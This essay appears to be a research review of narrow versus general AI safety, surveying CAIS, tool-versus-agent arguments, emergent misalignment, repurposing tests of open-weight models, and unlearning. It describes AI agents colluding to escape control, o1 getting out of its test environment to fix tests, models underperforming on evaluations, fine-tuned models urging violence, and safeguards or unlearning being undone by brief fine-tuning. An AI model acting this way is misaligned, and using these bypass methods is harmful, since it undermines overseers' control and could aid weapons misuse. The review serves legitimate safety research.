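CAIS relies on limiting a system's tasks much more than on limiting its knowledge. Drexler thinks that a translation service would improve if it knew a lot about psychology, chemistry and engineering, and that this knowledge would not make it act strategically. But the service would then be narrow in its purpose and actions, not in its knowledge, and someone who obtained its weights might be able to use its knowledge of chemistry for another purpose. In his 2015 proposal, by contrast, people would record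 exactly what each specialist had learned.

Drexler expected "ample risks" from his own model because services could give more power to bad actors, support addictive products and help people build dangerous agents. He also called for more research into when a set of services might start behaving like an agent. In a later statement quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he said that he did not mean to dismiss worries about agents and took their importance for granted.

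Carlsmith replies that many of Drexler's arguments are about agents that improve themselves or pursue unlimited goals. Companies may have strong reasons to build a more modest but still dangerous system that makes and carries out plans using a good model of the world. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all require this kind of planning, so AI that cannot do it will be unable to do many valuable jobs.

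Carlsmith is cautious about his own reply because people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities AI will need for a task. They might have expected writing complex code or playing StarCraft to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether the systems that did these things used such planning. So Drexler may be right that many jobs need less agency than they appear to. The disagreement is mostly about how many jobs this applies to and what happens when somebody connects the services.

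### Composition and collusion

Carlsmith gives the example of a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. One system proposes plans, and a second predicts how much each would earn. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical. A fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems. The combined system optimises for the company's earnings, although none of its four parts does so alone.

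The company has deliberately built an agent from parts that are not agents. Inspecting the parts would not reveal this, because the aim comes from how they are connected. Carlsmith adds that complicated sets of modules could also produce agent-like behaviour their designers did not plan.

A system designed only to answer questions may take little work to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate the probability that an answer is true, without taking any action. They acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. Ordinary software could automate the last two steps. As a safeguard, they propose having another copy of the system estimate each answer's chance of causing harm and block those above a set threshold, but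 they say technical measures will not be enough without law and regulation.

Collusion works differently because the parts themselves have goals. If two AI agents can each achieve more by working together at people's expense, cooperating is rational for both, and nobody has to program them to do it. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents with complementary skills could collude this way if they had a drive to preserve themselves. For example, an agent good at persuasion and another good at hacking might together have the skills to escape when neither could alone. Copies of the same agent may be especially likely to cooperate, since they would probably share goals.

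Drexler considers collusion fragile and thinks designers can easily disrupt it. He argues more broadly that a system made of many agents has a different structure from a single agent and need not have any overall goal. Both claims seem reasonable for services that work separately and cannot communicate freely. But they do not address the case of the automated executive, where the company supplies the overall goal and wants the parts to communicate.

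People could do some of the work in such a system themselves. Carlsmith thinks this may be a useful check, provided their work affects what the system does. An employee who approves every plan without reading it provides no protection. As AI gets faster, companies will also have a growing incentive to remove human reviewers, because the rest of the system has to wait for their approval.

The fourth premise is false if it covers every combination of narrow systems. A more defensible version is that a combination can be safe if people control its overall goal and the connections between its parts, and have tested it as a whole. Testing the parts separately helps, but it cannot establish that the combination is safe.

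### Whether developers and states would agree

Aguirre expects the AI industry to remain enormous under a ban on AGI. Companies would still need large amounts of specialised hardware, and could put their money into making smaller systems better and more varied. He thinks start-ups would probably have more room than they do now. States would also have a selfish reason to agree to a ban, because if nobody can control superintelligence, the power goes to the machine and the country that wins the race to build it gains nothing.

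Aguirre suggests that the US government fund an Apollo-scale programme instead of racing. It would pay for security mechanisms built into AI chips, methods for proving that a system has an off-switch, software that is much harder to attack, and AI tools for science. Bengio and colleagues similarly hope that international agreement will be easier once people can get many of the benefits of AI safely.

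In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern makes the best-known case for pessimism about tool AI. He argues against Karnofsky's proposal to have AI advise while people act, with one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

The economic argument begins with speed. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half of the delay can at most double its speed, while a competitor without a supervisor has no such limit. As AI improves, keeping the supervisor puts the firm at a greater disadvantage.

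Gwern then argues that the human eventually stops contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people mostly just prepared openings. Supervisors in other fields may lose their skills in the same way until they can no longer tell whether the machine is right.

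Gwern's last economic point is that customers want results more than advice. A driver who uses Google Maps really wants to arrive, preferably without driving. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the commercial pressure to remain.

The argument about intelligence is that an agent can always choose to only answer, in which case it behaves like a tool. The best possible agent must therefore be at least as good as the best possible tool, and better wherever actions help. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to act. It also compares the best possible systems, which developers may not know how to train.

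Gwern describes how a system can learn more by choosing what to learn from. An image classifier learns much more from one confusing picture than from another thousand pictures of dogs it already recognises. In a simple theoretical problem, a learner that chooses its own examples can reduce the number it needs for an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Ignoring constant factors, it would need fewer than ten examples instead of about a hundred for an error rate of 1%. Networks can also choose which part of an input to focus on, how long to compute and what to look up.

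An AI system that acts can produce data that nobody has collected. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and finding positions that did not appear in the human games. Gwern concludes that tools will be less useful and less intelligent than agents, so any agreement to use only tools will be unstable.

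In this second argument, "action" includes internal choices, such as a network choosing which part of a photograph to examine. Such a choice does not affect anything outside the computer or give the network a goal in the world. Many of Gwern's examples show that internal choices are useful, which is compatible with a system that only gives advice. AlphaGo became strong by acting, but only on a Go board, and it remained as narrow as before, so the argument is not really against narrow systems.

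By 2026, the market had largely moved towards agents, as the economic argument predicted. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as focused on building general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives much the same explanation as Gwern, that users want agents and building them makes business sense. The shift towards sandboxing at the second Singapore meeting fits this pattern.

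The prediction about intelligence has been less accurate. Companies mostly built these agents from general models trained to predict a fixed body of text, the kind of training Gwern expected to fall behind, and added reinforcement learning and access to tools afterwards. But this order of development supports his practical conclusion, because it means a developer with a good tool is only a few steps from having an agent.

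A developer who wanted to build only tools might also find that difficult. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its engineers intended. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. *Tools want to become agents* argues more theoretically that if someone asks a planning tool for the best use of her resources, the best plan may give the tool a bigger role, because the tool is one of those resources. She could still reject that plan if she noticed this. And o1 is a general model, so we can infer little from its behaviour about a program trained only on protein structures.

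The spread of agents shows only what companies do when the law lets them build what they like. Under a rule that also bound its competitors, a trading firm could keep its human supervisor without losing to a faster rival. Such a rule would be hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues compare the AI race with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both sides risked a catastrophe to gain an advantage, and see global coordination as the only solution. The fifth premise is therefore plausible as a claim about what states could agree to, but very doubtful as a prediction of what companies will do on their own.

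### Which premises the argument can lose

The first and fourth premises are about loss of control. They offer little protection against misuse, because a human attacker already has broad skills and can connect the tools himself. The second premise applies to both harms, since a smaller system is easier to check for dangerous knowledge and unexpected behaviour. The third and fifth determine whether people would use narrow systems widely enough to reduce either risk. To cover misuse, the argument also needs the premise that the domain is harmless or that someone controls who gets access.

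The argument could still hold without its second premise, because a protein predictor that nobody fully understands still lacks the skills to manipulate its owner. Without the first premise, the claim about loss of control would fail, because narrowness would no longer protect anyone from a system that tried to escape.

If the fourth premise fails, developers can keep narrow systems apart or supervise every combination closely. But the third premise then becomes harder to defend, since Drexler's services can replace a general agent only by working together. If the fifth premise fails, a company can still make its own products safer by keeping them narrow, but this does not protect anyone from a competitor's general agent.

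The third premise does not have to be completely true. Aguirre is willing to wait longer for some cures, and others might accept that too if the alternative were dangerous enough. But the more useful general systems are, the harder it is to persuade companies and states to give them up. How much they would give up depends on how good a system can become at one subject without learning the others.

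## Whether strong narrow systems can be built

In late 2026, the best AI for a job done mainly in language is usually a general-purpose model, even if the job never changes. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, went further and claimed that the most competent systems in any domain are general. They pointed out that the best models for mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. Developers who want a model for one field typically fine-tune a general model instead of training a new one.

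Protein structure prediction, driving and games such as Go all have strong systems that learned little outside their task, so general models don't outperform narrow ones in every domain. But they do so often enough to need an explanation. If breadth itself produces the skill, a developer who builds a narrow system has to accept a weaker one. If general models are better because companies spend more on them, a narrow system could catch up with similar spending.

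### Specialists against general models

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning in experimental settings, compared 24 general-purpose models with four that developers had specialised for science. The general models averaged 37.3% and the specialists 25.0%. One specialist scored 29.0%, higher than several mid-range general models.

The paper acknowledges that this comparison does not separate the effects of specialisation from those of model size and training, which matter a great deal. On the open-ended astronomy questions in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), scores among general models alone ranged from about 0.10 for the small Gemma 3 4B to 0.67 for GPT-5.5.

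A fairer test compares a specialist with a general model of the same size and family. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models judged the quality of biomedical papers, and most specialists performed about as well as the general models they came from. These were small models, but extra medical training did not guarantee better medical results.

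Specialist models do better when the task has a fixed form. One example is relation extraction, or identifying how the people and things in a text are related. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) fine-tuned a model with three billion weights for this task, and it averaged 0.821 out of 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.662, though neither had any training or worked examples for these tests.

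Results in medicine are similarly split. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), the medical model MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on writing management plans, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often won on the type of medical image they had trained on, while general models did better on unfamiliar types.

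The best recent result for a specialist comes from materials research. *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that extra training in the field raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B, a modest open-weight model, from 36.7% to 55.4% on a set of research problems. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest general models, scored 53.7%, which is too close to say which model is better in this subject. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) warns, however, that gains on a benchmark that developers have targeted can overstate how much improvement carries over to new settings.

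The same paper shows that most customers would gain little from switching between models. Across 14 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6% of the best score any model achieved. Adding Claude Fable 5, another general model, closed the gap.

All of these specialized language models began as general models. The materials model can probably still answer many questions about cooking, so it is not narrow in the sense used here. Its success shows that extra training on one subject helps, but not that a developer could leave out training on other subjects.

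The real exceptions have limited inputs and plentiful data. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit on about a page of code, so a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. Michaud and colleagues note that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a huge collection of text. A question in ordinary language can draw on almost any subject, so it is much harder to decide what a narrow language model needs to know.

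### Why breadth can help with a single skill

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network sometimes needs broad training to learn a narrow skill. They used an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s.

A small version has four task bits, say 1 0 0 1, and two switches. Skill A uses the first and third bits, and skill B uses the second and fourth. When only switch A is on, the network has to give the parity of 1 and 0, which is odd. When only switch B is on, the bits are 0 and 1, so the answer is also odd. When both are on, the network has to give the parity of all four bits, which is even because they contain two 1s.

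The network has to learn which bits belong to which skill from examples labeled with the right answers. But once it has learned A and B, it can easily answer the combined question by putting their answers together. For example, if both answers are odd, the combined answer is even.

The main experiment had 64 task bits and four simple skills that each used four bits, so the composite skill depended on 16 bits. Parity is hard to learn because any missing bit can reverse the answer, so a network that has identified 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Networks do not try these combinations one by one, but the difference indicates how much harder the larger problem is.

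The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple skills and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite skill within two billion examples, and most of those needed no more than about 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite skill alone, also for up to two billion examples. None of them learned it, even though the composite skill made up all of their training examples instead of a fifth.

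The mixed training probably works like a school curriculum, with the network learning the four small parities in its first layer of units and then combining their answers in the second. It would then need to solve only several four-bit problems instead of solving a 16-bit problem directly.

Results from networks with a single hidden layer give some support to the idea that the mixture helps because networks combine answers from one layer to the next. Only 19 of 40 single-layer networks learned the composite skill from the mixture, and they took much longer than the two-layer networks. Widening the single layer to match the two-layer networks' number of weights did not help. But single-layer networks still did better with the mixture than networks trained on the composite skill alone, so combining answers between layers cannot be the whole explanation.

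Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and do not know how strong the effect is for real skills. The extra data that helped covered only the four components of the composite skill, so the experiment doesn't show that a model needs to train on everything. A developer who knew the components of good biological reasoning could perhaps teach those and leave out unrelated subjects such as Roman history. But nobody has a list of those components, and training on a bit of everything is a way to cover them without knowing what they are.

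### Cutting a general network down

If a skill needs broad training, the developer could train a general model first and then remove the skills she does not want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small processing units in a network, but Michaud and colleagues found that skills in their networks usually shared neurons.

Researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity skills and tried to keep one family's composite skill while deleting the other's. They pruned the networks by switching off one neuron at a time, measuring how much this changed the errors on the wanted skill, and then deleting the neurons that mattered least. The wanted skill deteriorated quickly, but a short period of further training often restored it. This training was too brief to teach the skill from scratch, so some of the original mechanism must have survived.

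Even when the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, they could often recover part of the unwanted one. Some neurons mattered to both skills. The amount of overlap varied with the random starting point of training, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill completely.

They got cleaner results by preparing the network before cutting it. The technique, group-lasso regularisation, adds a penalty to the errors that training tries to reduce:

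training target = errors on the wanted skill + *λ* × the sum of √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …) over all neurons

The *w*s are the weights attached to one neuron, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum. The pull towards zero does not fade as the weights shrink, so if a neuron contributes little to the wanted skill, all its weights tend to reach zero. In the parity network, this let the researchers prune more neurons, and they could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

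The next experiment was an attempt to make small networks that recognised only even handwritten digits. Both pruning a general digit-recognition network and applying group lasso to it produced smaller networks from less data than distillation or training from scratch did, but group lasso was very sensitive to its settings.

Their language test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and measured how well it predicted the next piece of text in Python programs. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python. It was more efficient to prune the model straight away and then train it on Python until it recovered. For a given final size and amount of Python data, this method also beat training a new model from scratch and distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

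This advantage comes partly from Meta's original training, which the comparison does not count. The pruned model kept some of what it had learned in that training, while the other models started with random weights. Pruning is therefore a good way to make a small Python model if someone has already paid to train a general one, but the comparison does not show that pruning is cheaper overall.

Random pruning produced the result hardest to reconcile with the idea of a findable "Python part" in a model. Deleting components at random did more damage at first than deleting those the researchers rated least important to Python, but after moderate retraining the two versions performed about equally well. In one comparison, their errors differed by about 0.001 on a score of 1.3.

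Python skill may be spread throughout the model, but inaccurate ratings also contributed to the poor result. It was impractical to test the removal of every component, so the researchers used a quick estimate of each one's effect. The estimates matched the true effects quite well for neurons, with a correlation of 0.80, but barely at all for the channels that carry information between layers, where the correlation was 0.05. A better way of choosing what to delete might therefore beat random pruning. Michaud and colleagues accept that more sophisticated methods could work better, and that they had not fully tuned their language models.

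A more serious limitation is that the pruned language models were not tested outside Python. The experiment shows that a model can become smaller and stay good at Python, but not that it becomes narrow. It might still give useful answers about virology, for example. The parity results suggest that unwanted skills can survive heavy pruning, so a developer could not assume that they were gone. She could arrange training from the start so that some skills are easier to remove.

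Michaud and colleagues end with a more basic uncertainty about where a general model's abilities come from. If they come from a huge collection of separate mechanisms, each suited to a particular task, it should be possible to copy the relevant ones into a small, competent specialist. But if intelligence comes mostly from a single method that works on everything, a narrow system may struggle to match a general one.

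### Starting with a general teacher

In 2015, Drexler proposed having a general AI produce a nearly empty learner and then teaching each copy one subject. This would work better if a single learning method works for many subjects. A further round of compression could remove a specialist's ability to learn anything else. This matters because a specialist that remained a strong general learner would stop being narrow once someone gave it material on other subjects.

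In his proposed engineering system, one program would discuss the design with the customer in words and sketches, and another would translate her request into a formal description of the physical problem. The specialist programs that generated and tested designs would receive only this description, so they would not need human language. This approach is appealing for aircraft parts, but it is hard to imagine a similar translation for psychotherapy or diplomacy.

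Bengio and colleagues propose using their "Scientist AI" as the teacher that writes a specialist's training examples, based on its own theories about how the world works. They hope the specialist would acquire some of the teacher's ability to handle new cases while knowing only about its own field. They think existing methods for building specialists may be enough for many scientific problems, because most investigations stay within one domain. For research that needs more creativity, they would use the general teacher.

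Bengio and colleagues argue for generated examples because describing how something works can be much simpler than answering every question about it. Go is the clearest case, since its short rules can produce endless games. Biology has no complete set of rules, so the examples would only be as good as the teacher's theories. The methods for finding such theories had so far worked only on small problems in particular fields, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown they could scale up.

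A student model may also learn more from its teacher model than the developer intended. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites work by Cloud and colleagues showing that distillation can pass on misaligned behaviour. Choosing examples from only one field might therefore not stop a misaligned teacher from affecting its students.

Both proposals require building a powerful general system before the narrow ones, so they do not avoid its risks. Someone could steal it, its owners could misuse it, and if it were an agent, it could escape their control. Neither proposal helps a developer who opposes building general AI at all.

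Using a general teacher model to train narrow student models could limit how many people have access to the teacher. A few people could use it in a secure facility while millions used its students. An attacker with an account would reach only a student, and the developer could publish a student's weights if that student really lacked dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also propose giving the teacher no goals of its own, to reduce the risk that it escapes. Where a general model is already public, as Llama is, making a specialist from it adds no new general system.

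Developers have commercial reasons to turn specialists back into general models, and two papers used specialists only as a step towards a better general system. *SEAgent* (2025) trained AI agents to operate computer programs. A single agent trained on all the programs did worse than separate specialists, but a general agent trained on the specialists' successful attempts and then refined outperformed the specialists combined. *SAIL* (2026) trained several specialists from one general model and used them as teachers for a common successor.

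### Narrow training with broad effects

Most developers who want a specialist model will probably fine-tune a general one, which is cheap and often works well. But in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task can cause misaligned behavior outside that task, which developers might reasonably not expect. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, without telling the user about them. The training examples contained only code, but the model afterwards sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

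*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparisons that helped to narrow down the cause. Models did not show the effect after training on secure code, or after training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational material. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the flaws themselves were enough to cause it. The effect seemed to depend on what the flawed code implied about its writer's intentions.

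The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original rate was 20% on eight questions the team had selected for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions of that sentence, the speaker ended the friendship when the model had been trained on secure code, but threatened the other person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

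They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In most of the affected runs, the models had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the wider change appeared. Developers could therefore avoid the change by stopping training early, provided that they know to look for it and test enough versions along the way.

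Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and with training that rewards cheating on harmless tasks. Domingues and colleagues compared eight open-weight models across 13 fine-tuning datasets, testing them on questions outside the subject of the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misalignment. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single score may not show what has changed.

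It is still unclear why the change spreads. One explanation, which resembles the curriculum result in reverse, is that the general model learns something broad more easily than something narrow. *Follow the Gradient* describes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is a more stable solution, with lower training errors, than misalignment only on the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to find a narrower solution. None of their strong runs produced a model that behaved better overall and learned the task equally well.

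Another explanation is that the model already contains a pattern for imitating malicious characters, which the training strengthens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified such a pattern in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking it during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment. These results are fairly strong evidence that the pattern helps cause misalignment, at least in the models tested.

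*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) disputes both the persona explanation and the idea that different models share one general direction of misalignment. It found that harmful answers were more common when a question was closer to the training data in the model's internal representation, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and harm. If the paper is right, testers could predict which questions a fine-tuned model is most likely to answer harmfully, which would be more useful than a single overall warning.

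*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on how robust the phenomenon is. Its experiments produced misalignment, but the results were sensitive to small details of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers found that much of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length.

The results for good training data suggest that a developer who fine-tunes a model on accurate biology probably will not make it malicious. However, Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards somewhat. The danger of malice is greater if the data contains many bad answers that the developer has not noticed, or if the training accidentally rewards cheating.

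Fine-tuning a general model on biology data can make it better at biology while leaving its other abilities in place, so narrow training data does not by itself make the model narrow. Fine-tuning can also change how the model uses those other abilities. Testing only its biology would miss both problems, so the fine-tuned model needs to be tested as broadly as the model it came from. A network trained from the start only on protein structures has no general conversational ability for such a change to affect.

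## Repurposing and how systems are tested against it

A network that has learned only about molecules cannot write malware, but someone can still use it to look for harmful molecules. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described redirecting their company's drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of them, so the result does not show which ones a poisoner could produce.

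The model's narrowness did not protect against the harmful use, because that use was within its domain. To judge whether a system is safe to release, developers therefore have to consider how other people could repurpose it.

### Four routes

People can repurpose a system by instructing it, training it further, adding tools or combining it with other systems. How easily an attacker can use each method depends mostly on whether they have the system's weights.

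The easiest way to repurpose a system is to give it new instructions. Anyone with an account can ask a supermarket's recipe assistant about something other than food and keep rephrasing the question if it refuses. The company that runs the model can block such requests, notice repeated attempts and close the account. Someone who has downloaded the weights only has to get past the refusals trained into the model.

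Further training is harder to access. When a company keeps a model behind an interface, only the company and customers of any fine-tuning service it offers can retrain the model, and the company can inspect the data those customers submit. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable data, computing power and some skill can retrain it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that the skill is becoming less of an obstacle, because coding assistants can help people with both the programming and the biology needed to adapt biological models.

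A user can add tools to a model without changing its weights by writing a program that passes the model's answers to a browser or laboratory equipment and sends back the results. When a company hosts the model, it still sees the messages the model receives, though perhaps not what the program does with the replies. The company sees neither when the user runs a downloaded copy.

Combination means using one system's output as another's input. An assessment of one biological tool often misses risks that arise from the whole chain of tools, which Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) call the "daisy-chain" problem in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Each company sees only the requests that reach its own model, and nobody monitors the parts that run on downloaded weights.

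### From a feared use to a decision

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model it released in August 2025, shows how a test against repurposing works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release the way an attacker would.

Testers begin by naming a harmful goal and the kind of person who might pursue it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) covers biology and cybersecurity. It assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, data on the harmful subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

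Testers then need a threshold. OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage otherwise. The team had no direct measure of this, so it used proxy tasks, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols and answering questions about practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. Most of these tasks are harmless in themselves.

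The next step is elicitation, a deliberate effort to bring out the most the model can do. The team trained away the model's refusals, with little effect on its general abilities. For biology, it trained the model further with a web browser and specialist data, and for cybersecurity it used 264 hacking exercises. It kept the resulting models private. On one set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the release-style model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the adapted model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

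To interpret the scores, the team compared them with what people could already do or obtain. The baselines were human experts (where available), OpenAI's closed model o3 (which the company had judged to be below High), and three open-weight models that anyone could download. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the adapted gpt-oss beat o3 on one test by one point and scored lower on the rest. It was also worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

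The extra training improved hacking much less. The adapted model still scored below o3, and every model failed completely in simulated computer networks unless the testers gave it hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which training on hacking did not fix.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the adapted model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to that decision.

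The team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the threshold is about novices, and the evidence consists of test scores. Nobody compared how far novices got with the model against how far others got with only the internet.

Comparing each new model only with those already available can let the danger grow in small steps. Each release adds little, but after several the public has a model that no company would have released at the start. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and urged developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk. OpenAI had already treated a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind closed ones. If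 that lag held, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear around the middle of 2026. The next such release would then look harmless too when compared with existing models.

### Why a low score proves little

Let *A* be all the ways in which someone could adapt or question a model, and *T* the ways that the testers tried. If *s*(*a*) is the score the model reaches with method *a*, then

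highest score found in the test = max *s*(*a*) over *T* ≤ max *s*(*a*) over *A* = the most the model can do

The inequality holds because the testers use only some of the available methods. A test therefore gives only a minimum for the model's capability. A model that completes a dangerous task once has the capability, provided that it did the work itself, which is why OpenAI's team blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking exercises. If the model fails, the testers have learned only that their own methods did not work.

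Test results are less representative of a real attack when they count repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching a copy of some public software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a company's network probably could not.

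Black and colleagues make a similar point about biology. A vaccine developer needs designs that work reliably, whereas an attacker loses little when one fails. A model that usually produces nonsense but occasionally proposes a viable new virus could therefore be more worrying than one with a better average score. They call for "rule-out" tests to show with sufficient confidence that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. The goal is reasonable, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to achieve it.

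All of this assumes that the model performs as well in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may refuse more or perform worse, which adds another possible explanation for a low score. A high score is still good evidence of ability, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. Training a model to score as highly as possible, as OpenAI did, probably makes underperformance less likely, since it rewards success in the test itself. But underperformance remains possible, and a tester who sees only the answers may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the skill or is holding back.

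### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Researchers can check low scores unusually well after unlearning, because they know what the model could do beforehand. If the model then answers questions on dangerous biology no better than chance, it has either lost the knowledge or stopped using it.

Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test to separate these possibilities in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They collected facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on four-fifths of them and asked it about the rest. If the model could then answer correctly, the information must have remained in its weights, since the retraining did not supply it.

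They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining on only 628 questions recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in its original training, including hazardous ones. That is much too high for guessing to explain, though guessing does inflate the figure somewhat. A model guessing among four answers is right a quarter of the time, which would count as a 42% recovery if the original model scored 60%.

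The result was different for facts that the researchers had just taught the model, the birth years of invented people. For these facts, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Developers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from the original training.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed even less retraining. Unlearning cut their model's score on questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just ten examples that contained none of the hazardous material raised the score to 61.6%, and the model lost less than two percentage points on a general test. Those ten examples cannot have taught the model so much hazardous biology, so much of the knowledge must have remained after unlearning.

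The same study trained another copy of the model simply to refuse such questions. Ten examples brought that copy back to 57.0%, so the leading unlearning method of the time was no harder to undo than ordinary refusal training. The method's developers had assumed that users could not alter the weights, and it may still be useful to a company that keeps them private. But Deeb and Roger note that other researchers had extracted answers from unlearned models through prompting alone, which doesn't require altering the weights.

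If retraining had failed to recover the facts, that would not have proved that unlearning worked. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

### Models that resist retraining

A developer who cannot stop people from retraining her model might try to make retraining harder. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed training a model so that adapting it to one harmful task would take more computing power, data and talent, while it stayed just as good at its intended job. They offered this as a supplement to access controls and did not claim it would make harmful adaptation impossible.

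In this method, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training, measures how well the resulting model does the harmful task, and adjusts the starting weights to make the next attempt less successful. The developer repeats this many times, checking that the model can still do its intended work.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to language models. They reported that their method, TAR, produced safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. A later method called SEAM tries to make the attack backfire. Every training example pushes the weights in some direction, and SEAM arranges the weights so that the push towards harmful answers and the push towards good ordinary answers point in opposite directions. In symbols, it lowers

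cos(*g*<sub>harmful</sub>, *g*<sub>ordinary</sub>)

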